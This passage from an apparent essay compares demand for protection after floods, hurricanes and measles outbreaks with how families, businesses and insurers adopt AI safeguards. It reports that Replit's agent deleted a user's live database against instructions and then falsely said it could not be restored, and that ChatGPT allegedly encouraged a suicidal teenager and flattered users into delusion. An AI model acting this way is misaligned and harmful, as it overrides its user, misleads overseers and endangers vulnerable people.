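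Whether Congress will pass an AI safety law is still uncertain. Democrats won both houses in November, and Hashim expects a law in early 2027 that would require the most powerful models to be tested and approved. Revell (2026) noted in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto it. The journalist Casey Newton, whose argument Newsroom America summarized, cited social media as a warning. Concern about social media grew after the 2016 election, but Congress never passed meaningful regulation, and judges and juries did most of the regulating instead.

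Three months without a law after Coxon's resignation is weak evidence either way, since Congress took about eight months to act even after Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. If Congress passes a strong law in 2027 without a catastrophe, the executive who told Russell to expect a Chernobyl-scale disaster first will have been too pessimistic, though the July escapes will be part of the reason the law passed. If the bills stall while concern fades, he will have been right about Congress, at least this time.

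## Is the rise in demand after a disaster learning or attention?

Congress passes few safety laws, so it is hard to measure how disasters change its behavior. Flood insurance is easier to study because millions of Americans decide every year whether to buy or renew it. Their decisions after a flood help test the explanations for the lag. If people had misjudged a risk they could have looked up, demand should rise while the flood holds their attention and fall again as they forget. Demand should stay higher if they had been sensibly waiting for evidence, because they would have learned something from the flood. The earlier explanation, that costs fall on others, would account for a change only if the flood altered who pays.

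### Flood insurance before and after a flood

Standard home insurance in the United States does not cover floods, so homeowners buy flood insurance separately through a federal program. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) uses the program's records of every policy from 1980 to 2007. The government sets the price by flood zone and does not raise it after a flood. Insurance is available on nearly the same terms before and after a flood, so a change in the number of policies reflects a change in demand.

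In an event study, Gallagher lined up communities by the year a flood hit them, then compared the number of insurance policies per person in each earlier and later year with the number just before the flood. He controlled for lasting differences between communities and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year. Chance largely determines which communities flood in a particular year, so those that did not flood indicate what would have happened in the others without a flood.

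Gallagher's most precise data cover 643 floods between 1990 and 2007, each serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. The number of flood insurance policies showed no trend before a flood. It was 8% higher in the year of the flood, peaked at 9% higher the year after and then declined steadily. After nine years, he could no longer detect an effect. When a second flood hit the same community, the same rise and decline followed. Expensive floods had no more effect than cheap ones.

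The longer dataset, which starts in 1980 and records floods only by county, shows the same 9% peak. The rise took about 15 years to disappear in that dataset, according to the American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016).

People also bought insurance in places that had stayed dry. Local television news covers large regions, such as the Minneapolis market, which stretches more than 400 miles. Unflooded communities in the same television market as a flooded one had about 3% more policies afterward. This increase was a third as large as the one in flooded communities, and it lasted six years. Stations in markets with a flood broadcast more than three times as many stories about large floods as other stations. Once Gallagher accounted for television, living near the flood made little difference, except in the county closest to it.

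He also checked whether people responded more to floods that were relevant to them. If two counties have usually flooded in the same years, a flood in one is good evidence about the other, so a careful learner would respond more to it than to a flood somewhere very different. Homeowners did not, and their response was, if anything, slightly larger when the county most like their own had stayed dry.

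News of a disaster may also spread through friends. Insurance Journal's *Study* (2024) describes research that used Facebook friendships to trace the effects of hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017. By a rough calculation, the two storms led to 250,000 extra insurance policies in flooded areas and 81,000 in unflooded areas over three years.

### What a homeowner with the full record would do

A sensible homeowner might also buy insurance after a flood, because each flood is evidence of how often floods happen. Gallagher's benchmark for sensible learning was this formula:

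believed yearly chance = (floods on record + a) ÷ (years on record + a + b)

The terms a and b stand for what the homeowner believed before seeing any records. They matter less as the number of records grows, so both are zero in the following example.

People who estimate risk from how often past disasters occurred react modestly to a new one, but the effect lasts a long time. Suppose two towns have each had 5 floods in 50 years, and residents of both put the yearly chance of a flood at 10%. If only one town floods in the 51st year, its residents raise their estimate to 6/51, or 11.8%, while residents of the other town lower theirs to 5/51, or 9.8%. The gap between them is 2 percentage points, and after nine more years without a flood in either town, it is still 1.7 points.

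Real homeowners reacted strongly and then returned to their earlier behavior. Gallagher could match this pattern much better by giving older years less weight. If each year counts 20% less than the one after it, even a very long record counts only as much as five years at full weight, so a single flood changes the estimate of flood risk a lot.

| How residents use the record | Gap between the towns just after the flood | Gap nine years later |
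|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Each year counts 20% less than the next | 20 points | 2.7 points |

Older floods may count for less because people forget them or because people move. On average, 5.5% of a county's residents moved each year, and newcomers may know only about floods since their arrival. Gallagher showed that migration could produce the pattern even if nobody forgot anything. After a flood, insurance fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly level in shrinking ones, which fits the migration explanation. But counties where many people moved in did not differ significantly from the rest.

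The availability heuristic also fits, and it requires no learning, only a vivid memory of the flood that later fades. Gallagher's data could not separate the three accounts because they were policy counts by community, which don't show whether a family that dropped its policy had forgotten the flood or moved away. People's indifference to relevance favors the availability heuristic. All three accounts belong with the first explanation, although newcomers who never hear of an old flood are uninformed rather than irrational.

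People do not always learn about local dangers this way. Gallagher's *Homeowners forget about past floods when assessing flood risk* (2014) contrasts floods with clusters of cancer cases, where house prices changed much as they would if buyers used all the evidence. The cancer cases occurred within three years, whereas the record of floods covers decades. People may use evidence better when it accumulates over a short period.

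Many economists think too few people have flood insurance in ordinary years. If they are right, the rise in demand just after a flood brings homeowners closest to the right decision, and the mistake is letting the policy lapse. Some homeowners may be right to go without, since most paid premiums 30% to 40% higher than their expected damage.

### Insurance that disaster aid requires

Homeowners in high-risk areas who accept federal disaster aid after a flood must buy flood insurance, as Resources' *Buying Flood Insurance After the Hurricane* explains. Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, measured how much of the rise in demand after a disaster comes from this requirement, using policies from the Atlantic and Gulf coast states between 2001 and 2010. The number of policies rose by 7.2% in the year after a hurricane, and the effect disappeared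 within three years. Once she accounted for the policies that aid recipients had to buy, the rise was only 1.5%.

By these figures, about four-fifths of the rise came from a rule rather than from homeowners changing their minds. Purchases made because of the rule don't show that homeowners had misjudged the risk. They are closer to the fourth explanation, in which a disaster leads to government action, although officials had written the rule well before the disaster.

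Aid conditions cannot explain everything Gallagher found, however, because people outside the disaster area but in the same television market also bought more insurance, though they had no aid to claim. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2024), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households*, still found a 7% rise in uptake in the year after a disaster declaration in places where flood insurance is voluntary. The effect disappeared within five years. It ended sooner in inland states and was larger where there had also been a flood the year before.

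The size of the voluntary response is therefore uncertain. The 1.5% and 7% figures may differ partly because Kousky's data include high-risk areas, where many of the people willing to buy insurance may already have had it.

### When a flood is news

People can also learn from a flood what official maps did not show. In *Learning from experience* (2025), Petkov and Ortega studied New York City after Hurricane Sandy struck in October 2012. The maps marked a flood zone where the yearly chance of flooding was at least 1%. Sandy also flooded many buildings just outside the zone, whose owners may have assumed they were safe.

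| | Inside the flood zone | Up to 250 meters outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings that Sandy flooded | 87% | 32% |
| Rise in policies in the first year after the storm | 45% | 85% |
| How long the rise lasted | Three years | At least nine years |

Inside the zone, aid conditions again account for much of the rise. Petkov and Ortega found that between half and 70% of the increase came from a type of policy that the government ties to disaster aid. Aid recipients had to stay insured for three years, and most dropped their cover after that.

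Outside the flood zone, people bought insurance voluntarily, and they bought most where most buildings had flooded. They still held more policies in 2021, when the data end. Petkov and Ortega conclude that these owners had raised their estimate of the risk. The low price probably helped, since most of the new policies cost only about $400 a year. In 2013 the government released draft maps that would have moved many of these houses into the flood zone, but purchases did not rise after the release.

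A storm that does little damage can have much less effect on demand for insurance. In August 2011, New York halted public transport and evacuated hospitals for Hurricane Irene, which weakened before it arrived and caused little flooding in the city. The number of flood policies hardly changed.

The lasting rise outside the zone is the best support in the flood research for the third explanation, since these homeowners got new evidence and acted on it for years. They may not have been waiting for that evidence, though, because many had perhaps never considered the risk. The study covers only one city and one storm, but it shows that demand need not fade when a disaster gives people new information about their risk.

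### Managers near hurricanes

Companies employ people to manage risk, so they might react more sensibly than homeowners. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, tested this with 15 US hurricanes between 1989 and 2008 that each did more than $5 billion of damage. In a sample of 11,948 companies, they compared those headquartered just outside the damaged area, which had escaped by luck, with those farther away. Hurricanes have struck the US mainland about twice a year since 1850, with no clear trend, and one strike does not make another more likely soon afterward.

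Managers near the damage still set aside more cash as a precaution, an increase of 1.1% of total assets relative to more distant companies, or about $15 million on average. Their cash holdings rose for a year and returned to normal over the next. At the peak, the companies were also 62% more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk in their official filings.

A company hit by a hurricane loses about $14 million of its market value on average. The nearby companies had about a 6% chance of a major hurricane, so their expected loss was about $840,000, but their managers set aside enough cash to cover a direct hit. The companies still had that cash, so the mistake cost them much less than the $15 million they set aside. They did lose some money, because the cash earned a low return and investors valued it less than before.

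Learning cannot easily explain this, because managers who had just discovered a 6% risk would not have changed their minds within two years because no hurricane came. Disruption to the local economy does not explain it well either. Companies far from the damage but exposed to hurricanes also built up cash, and US companies in earthquake zones did so after violent earthquakes abroad.

The hurricane study supports the first explanation more clearly than the flood studies do. Dessaint and Matray found the effect in the same companies under the same managers, so migration cannot explain it, and the hurricane did not change who would pay for the next one. Fund managers may behave similarly. *Do Banks Overreact to Disaster Risk* (2026) cites evidence that they also respond irrationally to disasters in the short term.

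In the experiments described earlier, hearing that a property had escaped past storms made people less willing to insure it. The managers had also escaped, but they could see what the hurricane had done to their neighbors, which may be why they became more cautious. They reacted to the first and second nearby hurricanes, but not to later ones. Dessaint and Matray attribute this to familiarity. Managers may also have learned that they did not need the extra cash.

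### Vaccination during an outbreak

Demand for vaccines also rises after people see harm, but this can be sensible even for someone who already understood the risk perfectly. A measles patient can infect other people, so a case this week makes cases next week more likely, whereas one year's flood does not raise the chance of another the next year.

Suppose an unvaccinated baby meets 50 people a month, and each meeting with an infectious person has a 50% chance of passing on measles. If one person in a million is infectious, the baby's monthly chance of catching measles is about 1 in 40,000. If an outbreak raises the number of infectious people to one in 10,000, the chance becomes about 1 in 400. Vaccinating this month is then worth a hundred times as much as before, and when the outbreak ends there is less reason to hurry.

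Parents respond to the amount of disease around them. In *Private Vaccination and Public Health*, Philipson (1996) used survey data from 1984 to 1990 and found that children got their first measles vaccination younger in states with more measles. He argued that the more people respond to prevalence, the less they respond to price. For example, a subsidy may persuade some families to vaccinate, but this makes the disease rarer and gives other families less reason to vaccinate. Each family's vaccination also protects its neighbors, a benefit the family may not count, so the second explanation helps account for low demand between outbreaks.

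The 2025 measles outbreak in Texas greatly increased early vaccination of babies. It began in late January, and the country's first reported measles deaths in more than a decade followed, according to Truveta, a health data company. Babies normally get their first dose at 12 months or later, but in March federal health officials recommended earlier vaccination for some. In a study of nearly 83,000 Texas children, Truveta found that the early vaccination rate at 6 to 11 months rose from less than 1% to 20%.

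AJMC (2025) reported that monthly rates peaked in April at 10.0% for ten-month-olds and 8.7% for six-month-olds. The study included only children who saw a doctor regularly, so it may have overestimated the rates for Texas as a whole.

A Truveta scientist told The Texas Tribune (2025) that parents were "really scared". Their fear led them to act as they would have if they had estimated the risk accurately. The official advice came at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the figures how much of the response was due to the parents' own alarm and how much to what their doctors told them. An editorial quoted in Medscape's *Early Vaccination May Have Mitigated Texas Measles Outbreak* (2025) concluded that the rapid response had probably helped to slow the disease by May. Protection that people seek after the first harm can still prevent much of the harm that would have followed.

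Many of these parents would probably have vaccinated their babies a few months later anyway. In *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?*, Oster (2016) studied children who had reached school age without full protection, comparing kindergarten vaccination records with whooping cough outbreaks in the same county. After a large outbreak, the share of unvaccinated children fell by 1.2 percentage points, or 28%. Vaccination against other diseases did not change. Education campaigns about vaccine safety, by contrast, have often changed parents' beliefs without changing what they do.

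Oster argues that these parents were not responding to a change in risk, because an outbreak one year generally does not lead to more cases the next. She suggests that they treat the risk as zero until they hear of a case, much as people do with risks below their threshold of concern. The published version of her study, *Does disease cause vaccination?* (2018), concludes that the best model is one in which people are "both myopic and irrational".

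Her data do not fully support that conclusion. They record whether a child was vaccinated by the start of kindergarten, but not when. Some parents may have acted during the outbreak, when the risk to their child really was higher. The small effect of additional cases is better evidence of misjudgment. An outbreak of about 5 cases raised vaccination by 0.4 percentage points, and one of about 150 cases raised it by 1.2 points, so thirty times as many cases only tripled the effect. But this could also happen if the parents who are easiest to persuade act after the first few cases.

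Demand can surge in one place without rising everywhere. Goodwin Cartwright, Rodriguez and colleagues noted in *Delayed or absent first dose of measles mumps and rubella vaccination* that the United States had reported 2,065 measles cases for 2025 by 30 December, the most since it eliminated the disease in 2000, while vaccination coverage had fallen. In 2026 South Carolina had the country's largest outbreak in 35 years, and Truveta found that many more people over 50 there had their immunity tested. Testing shows concern, but it protects only those who learn that they lack immunity and then get vaccinated.

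### What carries over to AI

Homeowners' reactions to floods looked like mistakes because a new flood added little to what they could already have known. Gallagher assumed that each community's flood risk stayed the same for 50 years, and he had records for the whole period. AI agents have short records, and the risk can change with each new model, so a single incident may give people useful new information about the risk.

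Suppose the managers in the worked example start with a belief equivalent to one lost database in 100 years of use, so that a is 1 and b is 99. They then learn that 100 similar businesses have each used the same agent for a year without a loss. Under the formula above, they estimate the yearly chance of a loss at 1/200, or 0.5%. The safeguard breaks even at about 0.58%, so they turn it down. If a 101st business then loses its database in its first year with the agent, their estimate rises to 2/201, or about 1%, so that one accident elsewhere gives them a good reason to buy the safeguard.

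If the record instead covered 10,000 years of use and 50 losses, one more loss would raise the estimate only from 0.50% to 0.51%. Managers who rushed to buy the safeguard would be reacting to the publicity. A rush to buy can therefore be a mistake when a product has a long record, even if the same reaction to a new product would be learning.

A quick fall in demand is also harder to interpret for AI than for floods. A house near a river is in about as much danger nine years after a flood as before it, but a developer may replace an AI agent within months. A business that then drops a safeguard may have learned that the new agent is safer, or it may have stopped paying attention once the story left the news.

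Some AI risks also spread like measles. When someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, other people can copy it, so one attack makes more attacks likely until the developer blocks the method. Extra protection for a few weeks would then be sensible.

For AI, Gallagher's test of relevance would be more informative than the size or length of the rise in demand. The PocketOS incident was important news for other Railway customers, but weaker evidence for companies that kept their data elsewhere and gave their agents less access. It would suggest learning if Railway's customers added safeguards and the other companies did not, but attention would be the better explanation if everyone who saw the story reacted equally. Researchers would also have to exclude safeguards demanded by an insurer or a large customer, as Kousky did with disaster aid.

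Companies could stop reacting to AI incidents, as the managers did with hurricanes, and that could be more dangerous. Ignoring the third hurricane did the managers little harm, because it was no more likely than the first to mean greater danger ahead. But a third AI incident might involve a much more capable model. If companies have grown used to such stories by then, they could react less to it than to earlier ones, even though it should change their minds more.

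## How families and businesses have adopted AI protections

Gallagher could follow demand for flood insurance year by year because the federal program recorded every policy. Nobody keeps such a record for AI protections. Product announcements, lawsuits, surveys and insurers' filings are better evidence of when a protection became available than of how many people used it, but they can still help distinguish weak demand from a lack of supply.

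### Protections for teenagers who use ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents then read thousands of his messages with ChatGPT and found that he had discussed suicide with it for months. In August they sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. BBC's *Parents of teenager who took his own life sue OpenAI* described this as the first wrongful death suit against the company. *ChatGPT to get parental controls* (Graziosi, 2025) reported that OpenAI confirmed the messages were accurate but said they lacked the full context of the chatbot's responses.

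OpenAI introduced parental controls 171 days after Adam's death and about five weeks after the lawsuit. By then ChatGPT had been open to the public for almost three years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A mother in Florida sues Character.AI, another chatbot company, over the death of her 14-year-old son |
| December 2024 | Character.AI adds parental controls |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
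| August 2025 | His parents sue OpenAI |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI announces that parental controls are coming |
| 29 September 2025 | The controls become available to all users |
| June 2026 | A group of state attorneys general begins investigating OpenAI |
| 13 July 2026 | OpenAI widens its alerts to parents |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI |

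To use ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent invites a teenager to link accounts and the teenager accepts. The linked account shows less graphic and sexual content, and the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as image generation. If OpenAI's systems detect signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, trained staff review the case and contact the parents if they see acute distress. OpenAI warned at launch that determined users could get around the protections and that some alerts would be false alarms.

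The later changes covered more kinds of harm. A July 2026 update to OpenAI's *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian edition of the launch announcement, extends the alerts to other situations, such as when OpenAI bans a teenager's account for violent activity. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) added alerts about eating disorders. It also made the content protections automatic for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18.

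OpenAI says it was already working on the controls when the Raines sued, although the timing makes them look like a response to harm. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published about a week after the lawsuit, the company wrote that it had begun building tools for families "earlier this year". Graziosi read this as a hint that the controls were not a response to Adam's death. OpenAI has an interest in that reading because it is defending a lawsuit, and it gave no start date. Its claim is still plausible because five weeks is a short time to build linked accounts, train reviewers and consult outside experts.

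Even if OpenAI's account is right, its work on the controls followed a harm. The work began in 2025, after the Florida lawsuit had drawn attention to the same danger at a competitor. The Raines' lawsuit may have affected the launch date more than the decision to build the controls.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's promises vague and said the company should have taken a dangerous product offline. Withdrawing the model would have cost OpenAI far more than adding optional controls did. Harm can therefore increase a company's demand for cheap protections without increasing its demand for expensive ones.

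### How many families use the controls

OpenAI has not published how many families have linked accounts. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written in August 2026 for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children, Torney and Radesky listed this number among the things they wanted the company to disclose. Torney had called the parental controls "a good starting point" in OpenAI's launch announcement, but his organization rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall after testing them. Torney and Radesky also wrote that parental controls, especially on social media, don't help most families because people do not understand or adopt them.

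The nearest available figure for take-up of ChatGPT's parental controls is for phone controls. A spring 2026 survey of American and Australian families by the Family Online Safety Institute (2026), whose members include Google and TikTok, found that 49% of families with smartphone access had parental controls on the device, while 68% had at least one household rule about using it. The share using ChatGPT's controls is probably lower, since phone controls have existed for much longer and a parent can usually set them up without the child's agreement.

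Parents also can't protect a child from a product they don't know the child uses. Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen’s AI use* reports a survey of 1,458 American teenagers and their parents, conducted during the two weeks around the launch of the controls. In the survey, 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did. Even if every parent who said yes was right, about one in five teenage users had a parent who said no or wasn't sure.

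Requiring a parent to send an invitation and a teenager to accept it can reduce take-up a lot. Out of 100 teenagers, 64 use chatbots and 51 have parents who know they do. If half of those parents sent an invitation and two-thirds of their teenagers accepted, 17 accounts would be linked, about a quarter of the teenagers who use chatbots. The half and the two-thirds are guesses, but any realistic figures would leave many families out.

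These parents do care how their teenagers use AI. Only 18% of those in the Pew survey would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot. In a Common Sense Media (2026) survey of families in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, just 8% of parents were confident that AI companies were prioritizing teenagers' safety, and more than three-quarters wanted strong laws. Yet in a separate Common Sense Media (2026) survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, more than four in ten said a parent or guardian had never talked to them about AI safety. Over a third of those who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it.

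The simplest explanation is that many parents worry about AI in general but have never connected that worry with what their own child does on a phone. They have not considered the risk to their child, so learning that the child uses a chatbot at all would help them more than a better estimate of the odds.

Some parents may have good reasons to talk to their teenager instead of linking accounts. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that parents cannot read their teenager's conversations and that either side can unlink the accounts at any time, though OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does so. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) pointed out this weakness on the day of the launch. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, Zhu tested the controls for FOSI with a simulated teenager's account and found gaps in age checks, delays before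 restrictions took effect and exposure to risky content.

ChatGPT for Teens no longer requires parents to turn on content protections, a change Instagram had already made for its teen accounts. But parents still receive alerts only if they link accounts, so families who don't know about the controls miss the alerts that could bring in an adult during a crisis. OpenAI's age estimates can also be wrong. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that the software relies on clues such as the topics a user discusses and the time of day.

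Parents could not link accounts with their children until OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, so low demand was not the immediate reason families went without them, though parents might have got them sooner by pressing for them. Demand has mattered more since the launch, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how strong it is, or whether it rose after each new lawsuit, without knowing how many accounts have been linked.

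### Business safeguards and the Replit accident

Many businesses knowingly use AI but have few rules for it. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) covered 600 organizations that had suffered a breach, 63% of which either had no policy for governing AI or were still writing one. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed more than 3,000 business leaders and found that only one in five companies had a mature system for governing AI agents, although use of agents was about to grow quickly. Both firms sell services for closing the gaps they describe.

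IBM found that 97% of organizations that reported a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper controls on who and what could use their AI. To know whether the controls prevent breaches, we would also need the figure for similar organizations without a breach. If 97% of those also lacked the controls, the data would give no evidence that the controls help.

A missing policy also doesn't show that a business is late in adopting protection. A firm that uses a chatbot to edit emails may need very little, while one that gives an agent its customer records needs a lot. A survey would have to compare each business's safeguards with the damage its AI could do. Insurers would pay for that information, but they don't have it either. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, which found that insurers collected little data on how customers used AI and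 could not always tell whether a customer used it.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using Replit's AI agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Its messages then wrongly stated that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized. Within days the company began automatically separating customers' test and live databases, a safeguard that had been missing, and said it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan changes but not make them.

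Professional programmers had kept test data and live data apart for decades, so Replit could have foreseen the danger before any accident. Its customers were much less able to foresee it, because the product attracts people with little training in programming, who would not know to ask for the separation. Replit could also fix the problem for all of them at once.

Replit's accident got plenty of publicity, but nine months later Railway still let PocketOS's agent delete a live database immediately. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and their products differ. Still, this is what we would expect if technology companies changed their products mainly after their own accidents, whereas homeowners responded to floods they had only seen on television.

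### Choosing Chinese open-weight models

Businesses also choose their level of protection when they choose a model. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They found that both startups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

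The chairmen call this a security risk. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models instead. Their party prioritizes competition with China, so they have a reason to stress both how widely companies use the models and how dangerous the models are.

Their findings suggest that these companies will not pay much for an American model on security grounds. One possible reason is that a company running a downloaded model on its own computers does not have to send any data to China, so its managers may have decided that the warning did not apply to them. They may also think that any harm would fall mainly on the country as a whole, which gives the company little reason to pay to avoid it. Or they may never have looked into the question. The chairmen's examples do not show which of these reasons apply, but a higher price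 for insecure models would change only the decisions of companies that expect others to bear the harm.

The report's warning about delay is harder to dismiss. The chairmen expect removing the models later to take years. If they are right, a company that adopts a model now and plans to switch when evidence of danger appears would stay exposed for years afterward.

### Why insurers are withdrawing AI cover

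Many businesses have had AI insurance without asking for it. Insurers wrote most existing liability and cyber policies before generative AI became common, and CSIS reports general agreement that the policies' broad wording covers AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurance startup Testudo, told Ross (2026) that insurers were "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand".

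Insurers now want to stop covering AI harms under general liability policies. On 1 January 2026, a standard exclusion for generative AI took effect in the policy wording that many American insurers share. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if generative AI caused them. A narrower version removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and another applies to a company's products and completed work. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, proposed its own wording, which excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because the person suing it alleged that AI was involved.

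State regulators have approved most of the insurers' requests, but approval only permits an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained approval but said it had no current plans to use the exclusion. Fewer businesses have therefore lost cover than one would expect from the filings, though the number may rise as policies come up for renewal.

CSIS blames insurers' withdrawal partly on a lack of reliable prices. American lawsuits over generative AI increased almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. Insurers cannot calculate a typical loss when the costs of false or unauthorized output and of how companies trained their models have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors.

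A larger obstacle is that many customers use the same few models, so one fault could affect them all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses like the one in the worked example, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $2 million. Its claims would average $20 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, $40 million is enough to pay every claim in all but about 1 year in 670. If a fault in a shared model would hit every business at once, claims still average $20 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $2 billion.

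The insurer needs investors to stand behind those claims. If they want 5% a year for the money they put at risk, the insurer has to charge much more when losses arrive together:

| | Unrelated losses | Losses that all happen together |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Money the insurer needs available | $40 million | $2 billion |
| Yearly cost of that money | $2 million | $100 million |
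| Premium per business | $22,000 | $120,000 |

Real AI failures would fall between these extremes, since even a serious fault would not cost every customer its database. But hardly any business would pay $120,000 a year to insure against an average loss of $20,000. It would be correct to call the missing sale either weak demand or limited supply. Showing managers the true odds would not help, because they would already know that the price was six times the expected loss.

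### Do businesses want AI insurance?

CFC, one of the few specialist insurers that cover AI, added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reported the addition of AI cover to CFC's intellectual property policy in September. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance. Testudo says it can quote a price within an hour, based on which AI model a business uses and what the business uses it for.

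The limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer matter mainly to large companies. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks but faces claims worth billions. Even $25 million is more than twelve times the loss in the worked example, so the limit is probably not why a small business would go without AI insurance. The business might not know that the cover exists, might not meet the conditions or might find the price too high.

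The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. CSIS reports that more than 90% saw a need for insurance tailored to AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for a policy extension that explicitly covers generative AI.

Neil Kessler, chief executive of the specialty broker CRC Specialty, is less optimistic. *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) reported in October that he thinks businesses recognize their exposure but expects a harder conversation about potential losses and insurance budgets. As the title indicates, he thinks businesses may not buy until real losses occur. His company earns money from selling these policies, so he has little reason to talk down demand.

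The survey and the broker may both be right, because paying 10% more may not be enough to insure an agent. Suppose an insurer adds 30% to the expected loss for its costs and profit. The business in the worked example would then pay $26,000 a year to insure its agent fully. If it currently pays $50,000 a year for all its liability insurance, an extra 10% is $5,000. A 10% increase would cover the $26,000 only if the business already paid at least $260,000. Some respondents who answered "at least 10%" may have been willing to pay far more, but the published figure does not show how many.

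A business can also sensibly put off buying separate AI insurance while its existing policies cover AI, because it would partly pay twice for the same coverage. It might still buy a separate policy to avoid a dispute over the wording of the existing ones. Low sales of AI insurance in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that managers underestimate the risk.

Andrea Ward of CRC Insurance Services says in Insurance Business' *AI will define insurance's future, but coverage is still catching up* that demand is already stronger among companies whose products are based on AI. These companies face more of the risk, and business customers often refuse to deal with a supplier that can't prove it has insurance. Other businesses may simply want to know how their insurance treats AI. The head of CFC's US business told Sellers (2026), in *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them*, that brokers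 want clear answers about AI cover.

The 2027 policy renewals should help distinguish between the explanations. If sales of AI insurance rise as exclusions enter ordinary policies, businesses will be replacing coverage they lost, without needing a disaster to prompt them. If sales stay low through the renewals and jump after a well-publicized loss, Kessler will have been right. Researchers would need to know which customers had exclusions in their policies at the time, since a large loss would probably also lead more insurers to add them.

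### How insurance affects other safeguards

Insurance can reduce demand for the safeguards that prevent a loss. Suppose the business in the worked example has an old policy that would pay the whole $2 million, with a premium that does not depend on how the business manages its agent. The safeguard's $69,300 of benefit then goes to the insurer, so the business has no financial reason to spend $40,000 on it. If the insurer excludes AI at the next renewal, the business bears the loss again and the safeguard is worth buying. But its managers would need to notice the exclusion, which is easy to miss in a long policy.

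Businesses can expect to recover little from an AI vendor. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A business that paid $50,000 in that period could recover at most 2.5% of a $2 million loss. OpenAI separately protects customers against some intellectual property claims, including copyright claims, but not against most other harms.

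New insurance policies can increase demand for safeguards if insurers attach conditions. Beazley, an insurer in the Lloyd's market, asks structured questions about how a business governs its AI before offering cover, which gives businesses that want the policy a reason to limit their agents' access before anything goes wrong. But the answers are only useful if someone checks them, and CSIS notes that cyber insurance developed without a reliable way to do that. CSIS recommends licensing independent organizations to verify AI safeguards and setting up a federal database of AI incidents, so that insurers would know which safeguards their customers use and how often those safeguards fail.

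### What people will pay for safer AI

Outside insurance, researchers have measured concern about AI much more often than willingness to pay for safety. König, Wurster and Siewert measured willingness to pay for related features in *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022). They asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between hypothetical AI assistants with different features and prices. Participants would pay more for an assistant that explained its results, but not for one that used less energy. Explanations benefit the buyer, while lower energy use mostly benefits other people. If safety works the same way, people will be more willing to pay to avoid wrong answers than to stop a stranger from misusing the model.

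In August 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering to make it safer, after reports that some people had slipped into delusions while talking to it. Users who missed the warmer version complained, and OpenAI let them choose the older model again, as Graziosi noted. The older model differed in other ways too, and people who complain are not typical of all users. But the episode suggests that developers can lose customers by adding a protection, even a free one. The people most attached to a flattering chatbot may also be those who most need protection from it.

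### What before-and-after cases can show

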